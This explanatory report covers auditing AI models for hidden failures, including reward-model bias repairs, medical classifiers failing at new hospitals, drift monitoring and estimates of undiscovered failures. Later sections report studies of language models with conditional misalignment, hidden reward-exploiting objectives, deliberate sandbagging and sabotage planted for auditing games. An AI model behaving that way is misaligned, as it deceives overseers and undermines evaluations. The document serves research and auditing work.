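Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which training pushes the model towards other features that the reward model favours because length earns less reward. For example, a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to reward confidence. This is plausible, but shorter answers may also be less accurate because they leave less room to work something out. The experiment also used only one language model and one reward model.

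### Why a fixed audit set cannot certify a repair

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the effect of the repair also depends on which language model they train with it. In the standard theory, training changes how often a model gives each answer according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(reward/β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour.

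Suppose there are three kinds of answer. Padded answers are correct 60% of the time, short careful ones 80% and short overconfident ones 20%. The original reward multiplies their frequencies by 16, 4 and 8, then rescales them to total 100%. A repair removes the bonus for padding, so the multipliers become 4, 4 and 8. The table shows what happens to two language models, in per cent.

| | Padded | Short, careful | Short, overconfident | Correct |
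|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before training | 50 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Model A, original reward | 80 | 20 | 0 | 64 |
| Model A, repaired reward | 50 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Model B before training | 50 | 10 | 40 | 46 |
| Model B, original reward | 69 | 3 | 28 | 50 |
| Model B, repaired reward | 36 | 7 | 57 | 39 |

The repair helps model A and harms model B. But an audit on a fixed set of answers involves neither model, so it gives the same result in both cases, even if the auditors know the true quality of every answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing four starting models with identical audit data, for which the same repair has different outcomes: success, success with a shift to another spurious feature, harmful substitution, and overcorrection, which lowers quality without such a shift.

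Fixed audit sets can still reveal some failures. Huang and colleagues' calibration method estimates how much of a reward depends on length and subtracts it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied it to the reward model FsfairX in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better answer had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so only the separate results for each kind of pair showed that the method had overcorrected.

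Lamparth and colleagues show that developers can tell the four outcomes apart if they also train language models with the original and the repaired reward, then compare the models' answers on true quality and on every other spurious feature they care about. A version of this test that takes less compute generates many answers to each question and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The team recommends using at least two starting models and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

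As the team acknowledges, this evidence covers only the features somebody chose to measure. Someone still has to anticipate where the model might shift. That may be easier than listing every shortcut, because a feature linked to the one being corrected is an obvious candidate. For example, in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people describing personal conflicts, those endorsing the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not significantly do so in the Llama experiment.

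Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported enough evidence to establish a clean success, though some of the methods may well have worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth's team retested the methods. Twelve others measured an improvement in the trained model's answers but did not report the other features needed to rule out a shift. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on quality after training or selection. None measured confidence at that stage.

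### Repairs that choose what to correct

Newer methods automate part of the repair by changing the reward model's internal activity or weights. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting to find internal features that respond to formatting. Switching off the ten strongest improved accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on a test where formatting favours the wrong answer. The features were selected automatically, but the researchers had named formatting as the bias.

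Shinoda and colleagues corrected five biases at once: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. Their program finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with each property and holds that activity at its median. This mostly avoided the overcorrection seen with length calibration, but it also had less effect. When the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%, compared with 85.1% under a simple length penalty. Accuracy fell slightly when the better answer had fewer paragraphs, even though the program targeted that bias. The researchers suspect that the corrections interfered with one another.

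BiasReducer goes further by choosing which biases to correct for each new dataset. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained it to recognise seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. It then works in three steps.

1. For each attribute, it finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity that varies with the attribute.
2. It reduces the weight that the final layer gives to that direction, by an amount chosen to keep any loss of accuracy on other data small.
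3. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they vary with the rewards and by how much each correction would change the rewards, then applies up to a set number of corrections.

The ranking needs only answers and their scores, so nobody has to say which answers are better. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. Choosing corrections for each dataset worked better than always correcting the same attribute.

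The team also trained two language models with an original and a repaired reward model. This is close to the evidence Lamparth and colleagues ask for. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers.

| Language model and reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, repaired | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
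| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, repaired | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Length fell without an increase in sycophancy or a clear loss of quality, which is encouraging. But these results do not include stated confidence or accuracy on open questions, the two measures that got worse under Lamparth's length penalty. A general quality score from a language model might miss a decline in either.

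BiasReducer can also correct for only the seven attributes on its list. For example, software by He and colleagues suggested that one reward model favoured answers that repeat the user's details. BiasReducer cannot correct for that unless someone adds the attribute and examples of it.

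## Deployment conditions that no test included

A repaired model can pass every test on the available data and still fail when its circumstances change. A hospital might install the pneumonia classifier at a site with different scanners, or keep using it for years while its patient population ages. It might start X-raying people with milder symptoms, or use the classifier to decide who can go home when its developers meant it only to sort a radiologist's reading list. Training can also change a repaired reward model's circumstances, because the language model trained with it starts to give different answers.

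### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on the standard test. These models may behave differently once conditions change, and their test scores give no reason to choose one over another.

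They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early case counts. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%. A doctor who knew how long patients stay infectious could tell which version was right.

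For the main experiment on photographs, the team trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights. The team also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
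|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. The two sets of scores had no clear correlation, so choosing the copy with the best standard score would not have helped. Still, the seed affected scores much less than pixelation, which lowered the average by 56 points. Underspecification explains why the standard test could not identify the copies that did better on pixelated images, but not why all of them did badly.

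Reliance on a shortcut can also depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them matched human ratings about equally well. But the correlation between how strongly a version associated professions with women and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. An audit's result for a shortcut therefore applies only to the trained copy that was tested, and auditors should repeat the tests after any retraining, even on the same data.

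Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. An expert could easily have listed the camera as a risk, but nobody could have told from the standard test which copy would perform best on images from a new camera type.

### Two failures that new hospitals revealed

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on images from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but fell to 0.815 in Indiana. On new images from each hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined score was higher because the two hospitals had such different rates of pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861. The team could therefore have discovered the inflated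 score without a third hospital, by reporting each hospital's results separately. An expert could reasonably have listed the hospital as a spurious feature, since the rates of disease were on record.

However, removing the listed features may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove known confounders from COVID-19 X-rays, including large age differences and clues outside the lungs. The models still learned to use differences between the data sources. DeGrave and colleagues had expected images from a single region to contain fewer spurious correlations, but models trained on such images also performed well on internal test data and poorly on external data.

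The other failure involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model to warn of it, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent results from 11 groups of patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one study at the University of Michigan, the alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients they flagged had sepsis.

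*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one cause was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an order can predict sepsis well in past records but be of little use as an early warning. A doctor who saw the list of inputs could reasonably have objected to this one. It would have been much harder to foresee that the model would score 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at another. Different definitions of sepsis may also explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and the independent ones. When Wong and colleagues tested the same model at four health systems, it scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

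### How often performance drops

Recent reviews show that models still often perform worse on outside data, but the size of the drop varies greatly. Patel and colleagues found that three of Epic's models fell below the company's reported ranges, while its model for predicting patient deterioration scored 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it covered. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%, but another's specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%.

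Some models keep their accuracy on outside data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, lists a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78, but also a brain-wave model whose accuracy was 99.7% on internal data and 99.9% on outside data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* reports that three models for this eye cancer generally did at least as well on outside data as on internal data.

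These reviews cannot show how often deployed models fail, because most developers never test their models on outside data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies had done so, and suggests that teams with stronger models may be more likely to run such tests.

### Language models that misbehave only in some contexts

Standard tests can also make a language model look repaired when it is not. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three ways to reduce emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow harmful training:

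- mixing ordinary examples into the harmful training data
- training on ordinary conversations afterwards
- rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable

Each model received the same open questions in two forms, one plain and one resembling its training data. The table shows the percentage of answers that were misaligned for models whose harmful training data was insecure code.

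| Mitigation | Model | Plain questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 20% of the data is insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Only 20% of the data is insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Prompts give a legitimate reason for the code | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

Diluting the insecure code with other data hid the misalignment more than it reduced it. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 25.0% of the questions that resembled its training data when 90% of that data was insecure code, and to hardly fewer when 20% was. Training on ordinary conversations afterwards worked much better, though not perfectly. Rewording the prompts had mixed results. In the same test, 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 7.1% of GPT-4.1's.

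Another version of the rewording method adds one fixed instruction to every training example. In an experiment with false trivia answers, when that instruction was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model and 11.6% of the time if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In a different experiment, even an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring the bad behaviour back.

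Dubiński and colleagues write that testers who don't know the harmful training data are unlikely to guess which contexts matter. Testers with access to the data have a better chance, because they can write test questions that cover each of its formats and topics.

These experiments used small amounts of extra training, so the rates may not apply to commercial models. But Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training on chat conversations eliminated misalignment in chat-style tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model carried out tasks.

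### Testing at deliberately different sites

No study appears to have measured what share of failures a test at a new hospital catches, but the sepsis results show how much the result of such a test depends on the hospital. In one study that Patel and colleagues reviewed, the model had an AUROC of 0.72 at two of nine hospitals and 0.54 at another.

How well a model performs at a new hospital also depends on where it was trained. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to train models that predict deaths in hospital. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but those trained at community hospitals did not transfer well to academic ones. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 on average. Auditors should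 therefore choose sites with different equipment, patients and procedures, not just those willing to share data.

A model also needs a separate test for each purpose. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* compares two types of network at an outside hospital. One type scored higher with no lead time (0.864 against 0.818) but lower when predicting injury 72 hours ahead (0.631 against 0.759).

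Even testing at well-chosen sites cannot reveal a shortcut that happens to work at all of them, or a failure caused by a disease or scanner that does not exist yet.

### Releasing in stages

A hospital can first run a model silently, recording its outputs without showing them to staff, and then turn on its alerts one ward at a time. The closest evidence on this kind of staged release comes from Wong and colleagues' study of version 2 of the sepsis model. The four health systems used version 2 for alerts while running the old version silently, so the study compared two models but did not test staged release.

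Version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, which matched Epic's own figures. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, even though each had tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital that borrowed the higher threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. At the 60% setting, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. With a silent run, a hospital would see both the missed cases and the many false alarms before anyone relied on the alerts.

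A silent run, in which staff do not see the model's output, cannot show how they will respond to it, for example whether doctors will look less carefully at patients the model has cleared. Turning on alerts in one ward can show this, but patients there may be harmed before anyone notices the problem. A trial this small can also easily miss a rare failure, and it provides no evidence about changes that happen after the full release.

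### Monitoring for shift

Monitoring software compares recent inputs or model outputs with older ones. Unlike a check on accuracy, it can run before the correct diagnoses are known. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such software on 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group. They artificially changed the mix of patients and recorded how much a group's share had to increase before the software could detect the change from 4,000 images.

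| Group that became more common | Increase needed for detection |
|---|---|
| Patients aged 18–35 | 5% |
| Patients aged 65 or over | 30% |
| Inpatients | 30% |
| Men | 40% |

With only 500 images, the software never detected the increase in men. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. Testing more often causes false alarms. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

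Similar delays occur with real shifts. When COVID-19 arrived, the average AUROC of Kore and colleagues' classifier barely changed, and the monitoring software detected the shift late. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020 when they used 14-day windows. In another case, the software detected a change in a hospital's use of the BNP blood test. The change lowered the model's AUROC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

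*A global log for medical AI (2025)* reports that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, switched to a new kit for one blood test in March 2023, and its software detected the changed results in mid-2023. The model that ranked patients for nursing follow-up had therefore been using the altered values for some time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy (2025)* reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis model in April 2020 after a change in the hospital's patients triggered spurious alerts.

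*dashi (2026)* warns that checking each input separately also misses changes in how inputs occur together. Suppose half of a hospital's images come from portable scanners and half show a marker. If the marker moves from all the portable-scanner images to all the fixed-scanner images, both shares stay at 50%, so neither check detects the change, but a model that relies on the combination may fail.

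Software that compares whole sets of inputs could catch that change, but only after enough altered images had arrived. No check that uses only inputs and outputs can detect a shift that leaves both looking the same while the correct answers change.

### Refusing unfamiliar cases

A model can be set up to pass cases unlike those in its tests to a person. One way to spot such cases is to run several trained copies of the model and see whether their predictions differ. D'Amour and colleagues did not test this approach, but their results allow a rough estimate of how well it would work. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images and on 24.5% of standard images of the same kinds of object.

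If a hospital used a similar rule and refused every case on which two copies disagreed, it would turn away about a quarter of familiar cases and accept about half of unfamiliar ones. The copies agreed on 49.1% of ObjectNet images but were only 25.9% accurate on average, so they agreed on a wrong answer for at least 23.2% of the images, nearly half of those the rule would accept. Larger groups of copies might do better, but there seem to be no measured refusal rates for deployed medical models.

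Disagreement among the copies is also a poor warning when a shortcut improves the standard test score, because every copy may learn it. If they all rely on the hospital's marker, they will agree on a confident but wrong answer for a healthy patient whose X-ray shows the marker.

Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored version 2's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because these scores were unreliable. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria for sepsis during that time. If hospitals also withheld these scores, staff would have to recognise those cases without the model.

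## Estimating how much has been missed

Before a hospital deploys the pneumonia classifier, someone has to decide when to stop searching for failures, without a full list of failures to check against. Statisticians can use what a search has found to estimate how much it has missed. Auditors can also plant flaws in a model and count how many their methods catch. Both approaches rest on assumptions that real audits often violate.

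### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose the auditors run the classifier on 300 X-rays chosen at random from the hospital's patients, and the radiologists find no mistakes. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

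The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they have the same mix of cases as actual use, and that somebody notices every failure. Ten edited copies of each of 30 X-rays also make 300 tests, but if the copies of each image pass or fail together, the 300 tests count as only 30, and the bound rises to about 10%. With 300 independent tests, the bound doubles from 1% to 2% if the radiologists notice only half of the failures.

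The bound also applies only to the average patient. If 5% of the images come from portable scanners, the sample contains about 15 of them. Fifteen tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% on portable images.

### Two teams and their overlap

When auditors do find failures, they may want to know how many kinds remain. Suppose one team finds 20 types of failure, another finds 15, and 10 types are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the types on the second team's list. If it also found two-thirds of all the types that exist, the total is

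20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams have found 25 types, so about five are missing. This method is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists mark animals, release them and count the marked ones in a second catch. Software engineers use it to decide whether to stop inspecting a document or program, and *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists the two-reviewer version among common inspection measures. The teams must keep separate lists because, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, the calculation needs to include how many defects only the first inspector found, how many only the second found, and how many both found.

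Small numbers make the estimate unstable. With the same team totals, the estimate would be 10 or 11 missing types if the overlap were 8 instead of 10, and two if it were 12. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says suitable estimates need at least four inspectors.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because adding inspectors of the same kind doesn't remove them. Suppose there are 60 types of failure, and 30 of them involve traces in the X-ray that nobody can see. If the first team has a two-thirds chance of finding each visible type and the second has a one-half chance, they will on average find 20 and 15 types, with 10 in common. The estimate is again that five types are missing, but the true number is 35.

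Milder differences in how hard failures are to find also make the estimate too low, since both teams tend to find the obvious ones. This is likely in red-teaming, as *STAR* (2024) warns that people who choose their own attacks may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. The estimate is too high if the auditors divide the work, for example by giving one team the scanners and the other the patients' characteristics, because the teams then find fewer of the same failures.

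Some versions of the method allow for these differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether bugs vary in how easy they are to find and whether testers vary in skill. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, of which seven appear once and two appear twice, and the method predicts 24 bugs in all. A simpler formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, gives almost the same answer:

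minimum number unseen ≈ (number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice) = 49 / 4 ≈ 12.

Chao's figure is a lower bound, and the other estimates are also safest to read as lower bounds. An auditor with the two lists above should report "at least five more types" rather than "about five".

### Types seen only once

Suppose an audit has produced 100 findings, and 12 of them are the only finding of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be a new type is 12/100, or 12%. This is the share of the existing findings that would have been new types if they had come last, because for each of those 12, none of the other 99 findings is of the same type.

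The estimate applies to each new finding, not to each test. If the auditors ran 5,000 tests to get those 100 findings, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 12 / 5,000, or 0.24%. The estimate also doesn't show how many types remain undiscovered or how much harm they would do.

With only 100 findings, the guaranteed precision is poor. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability 1 − γ, the error of the estimate after N independent samples is at most

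1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N).

At 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 52 percentage points for 100 findings and five points for 10,000. The error should usually be much smaller, because the bound has to hold in the worst case.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. "Fails on portable images" could be one type or a separate type for each scanner model. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping texts by their wording counts paraphrases as separate types, which increases the number of types seen once and so raises the estimate.

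In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided data from wearable sensors into states such as "walking with the sensor tilted" and measured what share of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples. With their finest division, the share was about 95%. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by detailed diagnosis code. But almost any dataset will look sparse if the categories are fine enough, and a model may do well even in a rare state. Pal and colleagues also describe their method as Good-Turing, but they calculated the results from each state's share of the sample, which gives unseen states a probability of zero.

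Good-Turing estimates have a longer record in software testing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs. A "species" might be a route that an input takes through the software. The method can help even when no test has exposed an error, because any error would count as a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the chance of the next input exposing an error therefore cannot exceed the chance of it revealing a new species. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer favoured inputs similar to its past successes.

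However, the estimate applies to what the same search would find next, not to what users will encounter. The red-teaming program SURF, for example, tends to settle on one region in each run. If a run produced the same failure 100 times, the estimate would be zero because no type of failure had appeared only once, even if the program had never tried a prompt in Russian.

### Deciding when to stop

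Auditors who recalculate a bound every week and stop testing when it looks low enough will stop too early more often than the stated 5%, because each recalculation is another chance for the bound to be too low by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound that remains valid no matter when the developer stops.

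It works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the auditors start with a stake of 1 and bet against the claim that the next test has at least a 1% chance of revealing a new type of failure. A test with nothing new multiplies the stake by 1.01, and a test with a new type multiplies it by 0.01. If the chance is exactly 1%, the game is fair:

0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

In a fair game, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so auditors who reach 20 can reject the claim with 95% confidence. If no new failures appear, this takes 302 tests, only two more than in the fixed calculation. One new failure would nearly wipe out this stake, so the full method averages over bets of many sizes and starting points. On records of real coding agents, the full method gave tighter bounds than a standard Good-Turing bound, even one valid for only a single look at the data.

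This guarantee, like the three estimates, covers only the conditions that the tests represent. Three hundred clean X-rays from one hospital are no evidence about a clinic with other scanners, two teams that search the same images can both miss what those images lack, and a count of types seen once cannot include types that occur only outside the tested conditions. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from actual use, which can help if the difference is known. For example, if portable images make up 10% of the tests but 40% of the clinic's X-rays, auditors can give each portable test six times the weight of each other test, though no weighting will help if the tests included no portable images.

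### Forecasting a rare behaviour

Once somebody has named a failure, auditors can learn more about it from a small sample by measuring near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt will make a language model produce a bad response, rather than recording only whether it did. They then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate it to a larger number of prompts.

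If each probability is written as 10 to the power −k, the method assumes that k shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour (k = 4) and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance (k = 3), then k has fallen by a quarter. The forecast is therefore k = 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably have shown nothing.

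When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are useful warnings, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release. Their method can only forecast behaviours that someone has defined, and they tested it only on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, with prompts from the same source in both.

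### Searching for planted flaws

A known-answer test directly measures how well auditors find flaws. One team plants a flaw in a model, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. AI safety researchers call this an auditing game.

In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of four human teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench*. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. Anthropic's investigating agent later played the same game, with the success rates of 13% and 42% described earlier. Anthropic found that searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity were key to the agent's successes. However, Anthropic had used the game while developing the agent, so it may succeed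 less often on other models.

Two later games also tested whether auditors could clear innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), some models had learned to sandbag, or do worse than they could on certain tests. The innocent models could have odd but harmless habits. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it.

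| Game | Auditors and limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, two sandbagging | 3–4 people, 160 person-hours, no retraining allowed | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| The same five models | Same team, 80 more person-hours, retraining allowed | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Five models, three saboteurs | One person with an auditing agent's results, two hours | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
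| The same five models | Auditing agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs surfaced |

The team with far more time did much worse, probably because its opponents had built the models to deceive it. In the first phase it missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. It therefore classified one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average. Retraining on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

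In the sabotage game, the agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and its scores for individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage. The agent lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised the scores, and the human auditor recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An audit that reports only average scores could therefore leave out a failure that the individual scores had flagged.

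Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who already know the flaw can't search for it again. *AuditBench* replaces the people with an agent. The benchmark has 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and the agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. With the best tool, which had a second language model write varied openings for the tested model to continue, it found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and only one had to be right.

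The agent sometimes failed even when it had the evidence. It had summaries that directly described how one model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but it mistook this behaviour for sycophancy.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Results depend heavily on how researchers plant a flaw. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, but only 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw is more like those that arise by accident.

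Planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow extra training changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's internal activity. They could also be harder to find, because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, a model trained directly to underperform need not write out any reasoning about it, whereas a model that underperforms deliberately might reveal its plan. A natural shortcut in an X-ray classifier differs from both cases because it involves no deliberate concealment.

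The choice of flaws matters as much as the training. People can plant only flaws they have thought of, so a high success rate may just mean that the auditors had similar ideas. As with the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues planted, the test is more informative if outsiders choose the flaws.

Auditors can use planted shortcuts to estimate how many natural ones remain. If they find seven of ten planted shortcuts and 14 natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there are about 14 / 0.7 = 20 natural shortcuts in total. But finding seven of ten is compatible with a true detection rate between about 35% and 93%, so the total could be anywhere from about 15 to 40. If natural shortcuts are harder to find than planted ones, even 40 could be too low.

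### What a coverage report should state

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming. A hospital that reads "no significant failures found" therefore can't assume anything about what the auditors tried. The table suggests what auditors should record, with invented entries for the pneumonia classifier.

| What to state | Example |
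|---|---|
| Model and data | Third trained copy; X-rays from one hospital, January to June |
| Features listed, and by whom | Age, sex and brightness from three radiologists; portable scanner from a technician; marker from a language model. People wrote their lists first |
| Features dropped or not editable | Race, because nobody could check an edit |
| Combinations tried | All pairs of ten features, on 100 X-rays; triples only by chance |
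| Search methods and effort | Slice discovery on 5,000 images; two separate teams, 40 hours each, paid for missed cases as well as false alarms |
| Validation | Two radiologists checked the edits; 40 fresh images for each suspected slice; seven of ten planted shortcuts found |
| Estimates and their assumptions | Failure rate below 1% on X-rays like those tested (no failures in 300 random images); at least five unseen failure types, or more if the teams shared blind spots |
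| Conditions not covered | Children; other scanner manufacturers; screening of healthy people; changes in doctors' behaviour |

The report should also list the searches that found nothing and the hours spent on them, so that readers can tell a feature that passed from one that nobody tested. It should give the number of tests, each team's separate list, and how often each type of failure appeared. With these, another auditor could recalculate the estimates after merging two types or discarding a false alarm. The hospital will need new estimates whenever it retrains the classifier, buys a different scanner or starts to X-ray a different group of patients.
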